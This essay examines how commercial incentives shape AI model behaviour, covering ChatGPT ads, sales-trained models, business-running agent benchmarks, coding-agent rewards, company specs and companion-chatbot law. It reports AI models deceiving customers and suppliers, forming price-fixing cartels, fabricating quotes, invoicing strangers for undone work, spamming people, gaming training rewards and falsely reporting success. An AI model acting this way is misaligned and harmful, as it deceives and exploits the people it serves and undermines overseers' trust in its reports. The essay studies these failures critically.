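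OpenAI's central promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it says it optimises for helpfulness. It labels every ad as sponsored and separates it from the answer. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but no chats or personal details. OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. People can dismiss ads or switch off personalisation, and Free plan users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

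These rules stop an advertiser from buying a sentence in an answer. They do less to limit how a company chooses which model to release, because it can keep ads out of answers and still choose the version that brings in more ad revenue. Suppose 10% of chats with one version touch on things that advertisers want to sell, and 12% do with another. The second version offers 20% more chances to show ads, even if neither version mentions an advertiser in its answers. OpenAI has not said that it selects models this way, though it has given its staff targets for daily users, and more use means more places to put ads.

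Comparing answers on free and paid plans might not reveal such a bias, since the same model could serve both. User trust might not fall either. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. That is reassuring about ads people can see, but it is weaker evidence about a slight drift towards shopping, which users would have trouble noticing.

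So far, ChatGPT's ads bring in little per person. In August they reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, which comes to at most about a dollar a year per weekly user. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced better measurement tools and partnerships for attribution, which means tracing a purchase back to the ad that prompted it. This makes the revenue signal more precise, and a purchase an hour after a chat is much easier to train on than a subscription renewal a month later.

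Reuters reports that OpenAI also began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September. Presumably such an agent talks to the customer on the sponsor's behalf. If so, a label can still show who is paying, but the conversation itself is the advertisement, so there is no separate answer to protect from the sponsor's influence.

### Models trained to make the sale

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when training rewards a model for winning customers. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from descriptions of electronics on Amazon, campaign statements from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

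For each product, the model reasoned privately and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, read both pitches, commented on them and chose one. The simplest training method trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media experiments used the same procedure.

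El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked every message against its source for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Wins above an even split (percentage points) | Harm counted | Messages with it before | Messages with it after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
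| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The researchers also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Across both models and both training methods, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout, so the reward conflicted with the prompt.

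Some of the false claims were small enough for a customer to miss. A pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing in Quetta put the death toll at 80, while the article reported at least 78.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the method that raised misrepresentation by 14% raised sales by 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures combine one model's vote gain with the other model's disinformation figure.

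The rise in deceptive sales pitches from Llama, about three more in 1,024, may also be noise. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate. Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence, because posts with false content rose from about 17 to about 49.

Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but barely more effective, so the false claims were not simply a trade-off for better sales. Training may have taught the model to write confidently and in detail, which would lead it to invent some of the details.

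The use of simulated customers is a serious limitation. They read the pitches but never received the product, so they could not return one that had been misdescribed. When El and Zou replaced the customers' life stories with demographic profiles, the trained models again won more often, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. On average, misrepresentation and populism increased, election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

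El and Zou checked one result with real people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred those of the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive. The test did not measure how people would react to a false pitch after receiving the product, and El and Zou note that real users who can check facts might push training the other way.

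### Agents with a business to run

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had them run whole businesses. In its first simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran a vending machine, which meant doing simple tasks over a long period. Performance often deteriorated as the run went on. *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores each model on the money in its account at the end.

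The scores have risen quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. On a recent leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

Andon Labs also runs an Arena in which several agents operate competing vending machines at the same location. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 made up quotes from rival suppliers when it negotiated, and broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for a GPT model and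 one for Kimi. It noted that fixing prices could break American competition law, but then moved towards similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 over six Arena runs.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors, showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, and earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the earlier models' tactics. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship". In Andon's internal business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

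A firm that chose its AI shopkeeper by bank balance alone would have picked Opus 4.7 over the more honest Opus 4.8. That is market selection against honesty, although Anthropic released Opus 4.8 anyway. The link between cheating and profit is also weaker than it appears from these two models. Opus 5 broke far more truces than its competitors in the Arena, but Astra earned more than Opus 5 when each ran a business alone.

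Real businesses have been much harder for agents to run. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which gave the model the task of generating profits. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop lost money at first, that the agent claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and that staff talked it into steep discounts.

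The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the business profitable in a second phase, though people could still manipulate it. Anthropic saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a robust one. When journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in December 2025, it bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local news report from September, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

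Agents can also do harm without making any money. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and the directive to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours, they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents slept most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

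### An aim in the prompt and an aim left by training

In all these business experiments, people told the agent to make money, and nothing suggests that any of these models would pursue profit without such instructions. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that commercial selection gives agents a goal of earning revenue.

Opus 5 invented quotes and Qwen billed strangers without being told to. If every model gets the same instructions, as a fair benchmark requires, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 must come from the models, and most likely from their training. So training affects how far an agent will go for an aim that somebody else has set. A company that deploys such an agent can get ruthless behaviour even if the agent has no lasting goal of its own.

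Claudius, Anthropic's first AI shopkeeper, erred in the opposite direction. It was instructed to make a profit, but it gave discounts to anyone who argued for them, which cost the business money. This was probably because training had made the model eager to please whoever it was talking to, and that eagerness outweighed the instruction. A disposition from training can persist despite an instruction that conflicts with it.

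Testers could look for a trained profit aim by changing the instruction. They could give Opus 5 the same machine, tell it to break even and treat customers generously, and see whether it still avoided paying refunds. An aim that came from the prompt should disappear. If the agent kept finding new ways to build up its balance, that would be some evidence that selection had left it with a profit aim, whereas a single leftover habit, such as ignoring complaints, would not be.

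The difference between the two sources of an aim could also shrink. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several new benchmarks that score agents mainly on what they earn, covering online shops, a cross-border trader and a supermarket. A developer who trained an agent in such a simulator would reward it for its bank balance after hundreds of decisions. Because a simulated year takes far less than a year to run, this would avoid much of the delay that makes retention hard to train on.

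### Coding agents and the users who accept their work

Cursor's coding models come closest to a live test, since the company trains them on what paying users do. For Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor built the reward so that the model should speak up only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. A reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence has this effect. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

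0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.25. A reward that merely counted acceptances would favour a suggestion at every keystroke. ZenML (2025) gives Tab's volume as over 400 million requests a day, so even a slight preference for interrupting would annoy many people.

The penalty worked well. Programmers were interrupted by 21% fewer suggestions, but the acceptance rate rose by 28%, so they accepted roughly as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). A behavioural metric benefited users here because its designers had included a penalty for interrupting them.

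The reward for Composer, Cursor's agent for larger tasks, was easier to game. Jackson and colleagues began counting its invalid tool calls as failures, and they changed the reward for edits to stop its evasive questions. They argue that each such trick becomes a bug report because real users are unforgiving. But although Composer was exploiting a signal that came from users, they caught the falling rate of edits through their own monitoring, and they do not mention complaints from users.

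Most of Composer's feedback now arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete result. Training on that feedback would reward much the same thing as payment for finished work.

### Paying for finished work

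Payment for finished work is the best commercial answer to the argument about engagement. A firm that hires an agent to build a booking page can open the page and try to book. If the booking fails, the firm refuses to pay and hires another agent next time. Flattery and long conversations earn the agent nothing, so revenue selects for competence. Firms that buy repeatedly and employ people who understand the work should be especially hard to fool.

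This is probably right for a good deal of software, where a program either runs or does not. How far it extends depends on how often the buyer discovers bad work. Suppose a firm pays $100 for a review of its website's security. A proper review costs the provider $40 in computing, and a quick skim that produces an equally polished report costs $10. Skimming saves $30. If the firm finds out, which happens with probability *d*, it refuses to pay and takes away future business worth *V* in profit. The proper review is more profitable only if

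*d* × (100 + *V*) > 30

If there is no future business to lose, the firm must catch bad reviews more than 30% of the time to make skimming unprofitable. If future business is worth $200, the threshold falls to 10%. The firm will notice a broken booking page almost every time, which is well above either threshold. It may not catch enough bad security reviews, because it learns that the reviewer missed something only if somebody breaks in. If that happens 2% of the time, skimming remains more profitable until future business is worth $1,400.

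The agent doesn't have to do this calculation. Skimming will spread wherever the inequality fails if the provider trains on accepted reports or keeps whichever version earns the most. The same weakness affects tax advice, legal research, translation into a language the buyer cannot read, and code for customers who can see that a program runs but not that it leaks passwords. An edit that stays in the codebase counts as a success for Composer, even if it contains a flaw that nobody has found.

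For such work, payment on acceptance rewards whatever persuades the buyer to accept. In a user study by Wen and colleagues, trained models persuaded people that wrong answers were correct, which suggests that models can learn to do this. The buyer may also discover a fault only months later, after many newer versions have replaced the one responsible.

The buyer of an agent checks only what matters to him, even when he could check everything. A retailer that pays a sales agent for each sale can count the sales exactly, but it can't tell from the count whether the agent lied to make them. Customers who were told that a watch case is silicone will eventually find out if it isn't, and they may return it. They are less likely to find out that the agents of two competing shops agreed on the price.

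## Rules, measures and business models that work against engagement

Payment for finished work removes the reward for holding someone's attention, but it suits only work that a buyer can judge. Few people could say what result a conversation about their marriage should have produced. The fourth premise therefore holds for products like companion apps unless something else restrains the company. A restraint can change the metric that decides which behaviour survives, lengthen the measurement period, or penalise harmful behaviour that scores well. It also has to keep working when it reduces the company's revenue, since otherwise it only forbids what the company had no reason to do.

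### What companies promise

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects people to keep subscribing if ChatGPT helps them.

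The post therefore replaces one engagement metric with another measured over a longer period. This is probably an improvement, although the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had also done well on return visits. The post also argues that OpenAI's goals match its users' goals because satisfied people subscribe. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, but six months later OpenAI began testing them on its cheapest plans. Users on those plans see fewer ads if they finish quickly, so the argument now applies less well to them.

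OpenAI's Model Spec also restricts the model's own aims. The October 2025 version forbids the assistant to "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue" revenue or upselling for OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Neither developers nor users can override this root-level rule. The rule also forbids self-preservation as an aim, which would rule out a model that pleases people to avoid being replaced. In the Spec's example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan but needs only coding hints and help with emails, so the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough.

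The rule restrains OpenAI's commercial interests but lets agents serve those of its business customers. In one example, a shop has told its agent not to volunteer competitors' products. When a shopper asks for one, the agent may decline and steer the conversation back to the shop's goods. An agent can work to increase a business's sales without breaking the rule, because the aim comes from a permitted instruction.

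In October 2025, the rule's list of forbidden aims did not mention time spent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same section as a commitment to optimise for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which hours were good for the user, which OpenAI cannot determine from usage data.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. Claude may accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, a person who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she does, she needs a different kind of help. Anthropic also tells Claude not to value the company's commercial success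 for its own sake.

OpenAI's rule names forbidden aims, which makes breaches easier to spot. Anthropic's standard also covers reliance that brings in no extra money, but to apply it Claude has to guess what a person would endorse on reflection, often from a single conversation.

OpenAI has since addressed reliance more directly. It now trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, using definitions that clinicians helped to write, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise on healthy use, and in August 2026 it clarified its principles on relationships with teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Unlike a general statement about helping people thrive, treating attachment as a safety risk could give staff grounds to block a popular version of ChatGPT.

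During long sessions, ChatGPT also shows users a question about whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI says it will keep tuning the reminders so that they feel natural, but it has not said how. If it used A/B tests that measured return visits, it might choose the reminder that people found easiest to dismiss.

### What outsiders can verify

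Anyone can ask ChatGPT about upgrading and see whether it pushes the paid plan. Larger tests check model behavior systematically. *SpecEval* (2025) turns the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collects answers from 16 models and uses language models to judge whether the answers comply. OpenAI's own suite, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), is meant to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement over successive models, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to testing older models against newer rules.

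These tests examine answers, but the promise about revenue and time also covers how the company trains its models. OpenAI lists that promise among commitments that go "beyond directly measurable model behavior", and says the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. A company could keep every answer within its rules and still release whichever candidate model brought the most people back.

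Suppose an auditor suspects that a new version of an AI agent steers conversations towards shopping. If she compared about 3,800 chats from each version, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of chats that turn to shopping. She would still need the company's test results and the records of its release decisions to learn which share was closer to what users needed, and whether advertising revenue had influenced the choice of version.

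OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. One reason it gives is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A chatbot that declines to upsell in every test may therefore still upsell in situations the tests did not cover.

OpenAI has a mixed record of following its principles when they conflict with its commercial interests. It withdrew a model version that had done well in its own tests, but later restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Two months after the post that played down the importance of time spent, the head of ChatGPT was directing staff to a daily-user target. Neither the restoration nor the target clearly broke a published rule, which suggests that the rules leave managers considerable discretion.

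### Measures that could replace engagement

A company can survey users directly about whether they benefit, but the result depends on whom it asks. Suppose it assigns 1,000 people to each of two versions of a product. Version A satisfies 700 people and keeps all 1,000. Version B also satisfies 700 but drives away 200 of the dissatisfied people. Among the people still using each version, satisfaction is 70% for A and 87.5% for B. To avoid rewarding B, the company would have to survey everyone it assigned to each version, including those who left.

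A model can also learn to satisfy users in ways that harm them. For example, Williams and colleagues' chatbot told customers that a failed booking had worked. A survey a month later would catch that lie, because by then the customer would know they had no ticket. It would be less likely to catch flattery that led to a bad decision, because measuring satisfaction later helps mostly with harms that users eventually discover.

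Tests can detect manipulation without relying on users to notice it. In 2025, Esben Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts intended to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, including sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, and fostering a false sense of friendship to keep the user. Language models judge the answers. The researchers tested 14 chatbots and found such behaviour in nearly half of the conversations.

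A company could game a test like this by training on its prompts or on new ones in the same style. The model might then behave well in conversations that resemble the test. A fixed set of short prompts also misses reliance that builds up over weeks and tactics that a model uses on only a few susceptible people, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

One way to make such tests last longer is to define them by strategy. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, posed as teenage users in Europe on 17 platforms with at least 45 million monthly users each in the EU. They catalogued 63 designs that prolong use and recorded 583 instances of them. Social media platforms used twice as many as the others. The researchers grouped the designs into four strategies:

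- pressuring people, for instance through social obligations
- enticing them with pleasure, curiosity or rewards
- lulling them into continuing without a decision
- trapping them by making it hard to stop

Chen and colleagues expect these strategies to outlast particular designs, which would give regulators a steadier target. They studied interfaces, but the categories fit chatbots quite well. A companion chatbot that says it will be lonely is pressuring the user, and one that ends with a teaser is enticing them. The number of instances would still be a poor target, because a company could remove ten minor designs and keep the one that mattered most.

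The study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service for their potential to disempower the user. A person counts as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation can score badly even if the user enjoyed it.

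The ratings measure potential harm, so they don't show what happened to the person afterwards. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis without the conversations. And if a company trained its models to avoid bad ratings, the models could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations, as happened with Williams and colleagues' filters.

A measure will probably stay informative for longer if a company uses it only to reject versions and never trains on it. But this can greatly reduce gains in engagement. In the earlier worked example, shipping the most engaging of five candidates raised engagement by 1.16 standard deviations per release. If the company first rejects every candidate that is more sycophantic than the current version, and ships nothing when no remaining candidate is more engaging than the current version, the expected gain falls to about 0.34, and 45% of rounds end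 without a release.

If the sycophancy test is accurate, sycophancy stops rising, but the company gives up about 70% of its growth in engagement. A manager who is behind on a growth target would be tempted to loosen the test's threshold. The company can also lose much of that growth with an inaccurate test and still release an agent that flatters users in ways the test does not measure.

### A mode trained for well-being

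Anderson and colleagues want companies to change both the metric and the time horizon, at least for users who ask for it. In their proposed mode for long-term well-being, training would reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks alongside them or a "coach" that challenges them. To avoid paternalism, the assistant would state its objective, explain any disagreement and let the user overrule it.

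They would leave the usual training in place for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge an answer immediately. They are concerned about advice on people's lives. Suppose someone keeps asking whether a person she likes is interested in her, and each time the assistant says he is probably just busy. No single answer is clearly wrong, but over several weeks the reassurance can keep her from looking honestly at the situation. Training that scores one answer at a time never penalises this.

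The difficulty is to measure what the mode is for. Anderson and colleagues describe three methods, in order of cost:

| Training signal | How it works | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features of single replies | Score each reply for things psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty | Researchers must confirm that these features lead to better outcomes |
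| Predicted outcomes | Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out | Somebody must first decide which outcomes count |
| Compared outcomes | Prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity | The company must follow people over time |

Each method has a weakness that an assistant could learn to exploit. The assistant could produce the features without the benefit, for instance by praising uncertainty when the user needs a clear answer. It could also exploit errors in the prediction model, as chatbots already do with reward models. Comparing actual outcomes is harder to game, but the assistant could still influence how people remember and describe what happened.

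A company with a large audience could collect enough answers to detect small differences in well-being. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would need about 6,300 answers for each version. If only 5% of people replied to a follow-up, it would have to contact about 125,000 users per version, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience. Bias is the harder problem, because the people who answer may differ from those who do not, and a larger sample would not correct that.

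Following people for weeks also means collecting sensitive information about them. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and ask that follow-ups be voluntary and collect as little information as possible. But they argue that companies already optimise engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives over the long term, and do not audit the results.

Offering the mode only to people who opt in answers part of the paternalism objection, but it limits how much the mode can do. People who enjoy flattery and see no harm in it have little reason to opt in. A company that earns more from longer use also has a reason to put the option where few people will find it. Anderson and colleagues ask companies to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update. This would expose a mode that had drifted back towards engagement,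 but the company would face no penalty unless users or regulators imposed one.

They also reject the idea that a company can fix the product around the model without changing how the model is trained. If training still rewards approval, they argue, the model's behaviour will keep counteracting whatever the designers add, and later optimisation may gradually undo those additions. Most of the law on companion chatbots targets the product and leaves training alone.

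### Companion-chatbot laws and addictive design

The main laws and cases differ in how close they come to the training process:

| Law or case | What it requires or forbids | Does it reach training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots must disclose the AI to users who might otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal users. Users known to be minors get a break reminder at least every three hours | Hardly. It regulates notices, protocols and sexual content for minors |
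| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Operators need a protocol for suicidal users and must regularly remind people that they are not talking to a human | Hardly |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their free choice | Mostly the interface |
| EU Digital Services Act, duties on systemic risk | Very large platforms must assess and reduce serious risks, including those from addictive design | It can, where a recommender's objective causes the risk |
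| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies may not supply or use AI systems whose manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Indirectly, since it applies however the behaviour arose |
| California's coordinated cases on adolescent social media addiction | Plaintiffs seek compensation for harm they attribute to addictive design | Potentially, if a court treats ranking as part of the design |

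An earlier draft of SB 243 addressed the incentive to increase engagement more directly. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbots more. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed. The final law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company can be liable under it for leaving out a break reminder, but not merely for training a chatbot to keep adults talking. Several other states took up companion-chatbot bills in 2026.

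European regulators have gone further with social media. Banchio and colleagues note that in February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act for its addictive design. The Commission said that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could foster compulsive use and reduce self-control, and that TikTok might have to change its recommender system as well as its interface. TikTok can respond before any final decision. In the same month, the Commission opened proceedings against the retailer Shein, partly over engagement-based design.

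A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If an addictive feature raises revenue by 5% and the case takes three years, the feature earns 15% of a year's revenue in that time, well over the largest possible fine. An order to change the design would probably matter more than the fine, especially if it covered the recommender's objective.

These platform rules apply less clearly to chatbots, because legislators wrote them mainly for services that carry other people's posts and goods, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. The AI Act's ban fits chatbots better, but a regulator would have to show both a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm. Slight flattery spread across millions of conversations might not meet that standard.

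In the United States, the first bellwether trial in California's coordinated cases, a test case that helps the parties in many similar lawsuits estimate what their claims are worth, began in January 2026. The plaintiffs focus on design partly because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. A chatbot company may find it harder to claim that protection, because its own model generates the text. Claims for damages could extend to how a system was trained even if no statute mentions training, because lawyers can ask for internal documents on what it was optimised for. But damages come years after the harm, and a company may respond by removing only its most visible features.

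### Users and rivals

People who dislike what a product does to them can complain or leave. Complaints reach a company fastest when a fault is obvious, as ChatGPT's flattery was in April 2025. But users also complained that GPT-5 seemed cold and that GPT-4o was gone, so public pressure does not consistently favour users' welfare.

Chen and colleagues cite surveys in which about 40% of teenagers wished they spent less time on devices and social media. Some delete the apps that demand too much attention or let friends change their passwords to lock them out, but many still struggle to change their habits. A company that measures only retention would count these people as satisfied until they managed to leave.

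Competition can discipline a company for faults that customers recognise. OpenAI relies on this in its Model Spec, which gives businesses wide freedom to restrict what their chatbots do. It says it trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition seems a reasonable check on a chatbot that refuses to answer ordinary questions, but it offers less protection against one that pleases its users too much.

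In the model by Banchio and colleagues, rules that help rivals, such as requiring a platform to let people take their data elsewhere, do not benefit users when few of them foresee that some content will harm them. Campaigns and warning labels can increase that number, which gives platforms more reason to cut harmful content. But if the dominant platform has a large enough advantage, its improved feed may draw all users back, leaving rivals with none. Banchio and colleagues therefore recommend combining competition policy with awareness campaigns and limits on harmful content.

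Age limits could also help adults. If teenagers are less likely than adults to foresee harm, a ban such as Australia's for under-16s raises the share of remaining users who foresee it. A platform would then lose more by driving those users away, so it may show everyone less harmful content. This theoretical prediction would fail if most of the remaining adults were as unaware as teenagers.

Business customers are in a stronger position than either group. A firm that pays for a coding agent by the message can see on its invoice what unnecessary messages cost, compare that with a rival provider's bill, and put limits on such messages in the contract. A person who pays a flat fee for a companion app has no comparable record of what he lost by spending extra hours on it.
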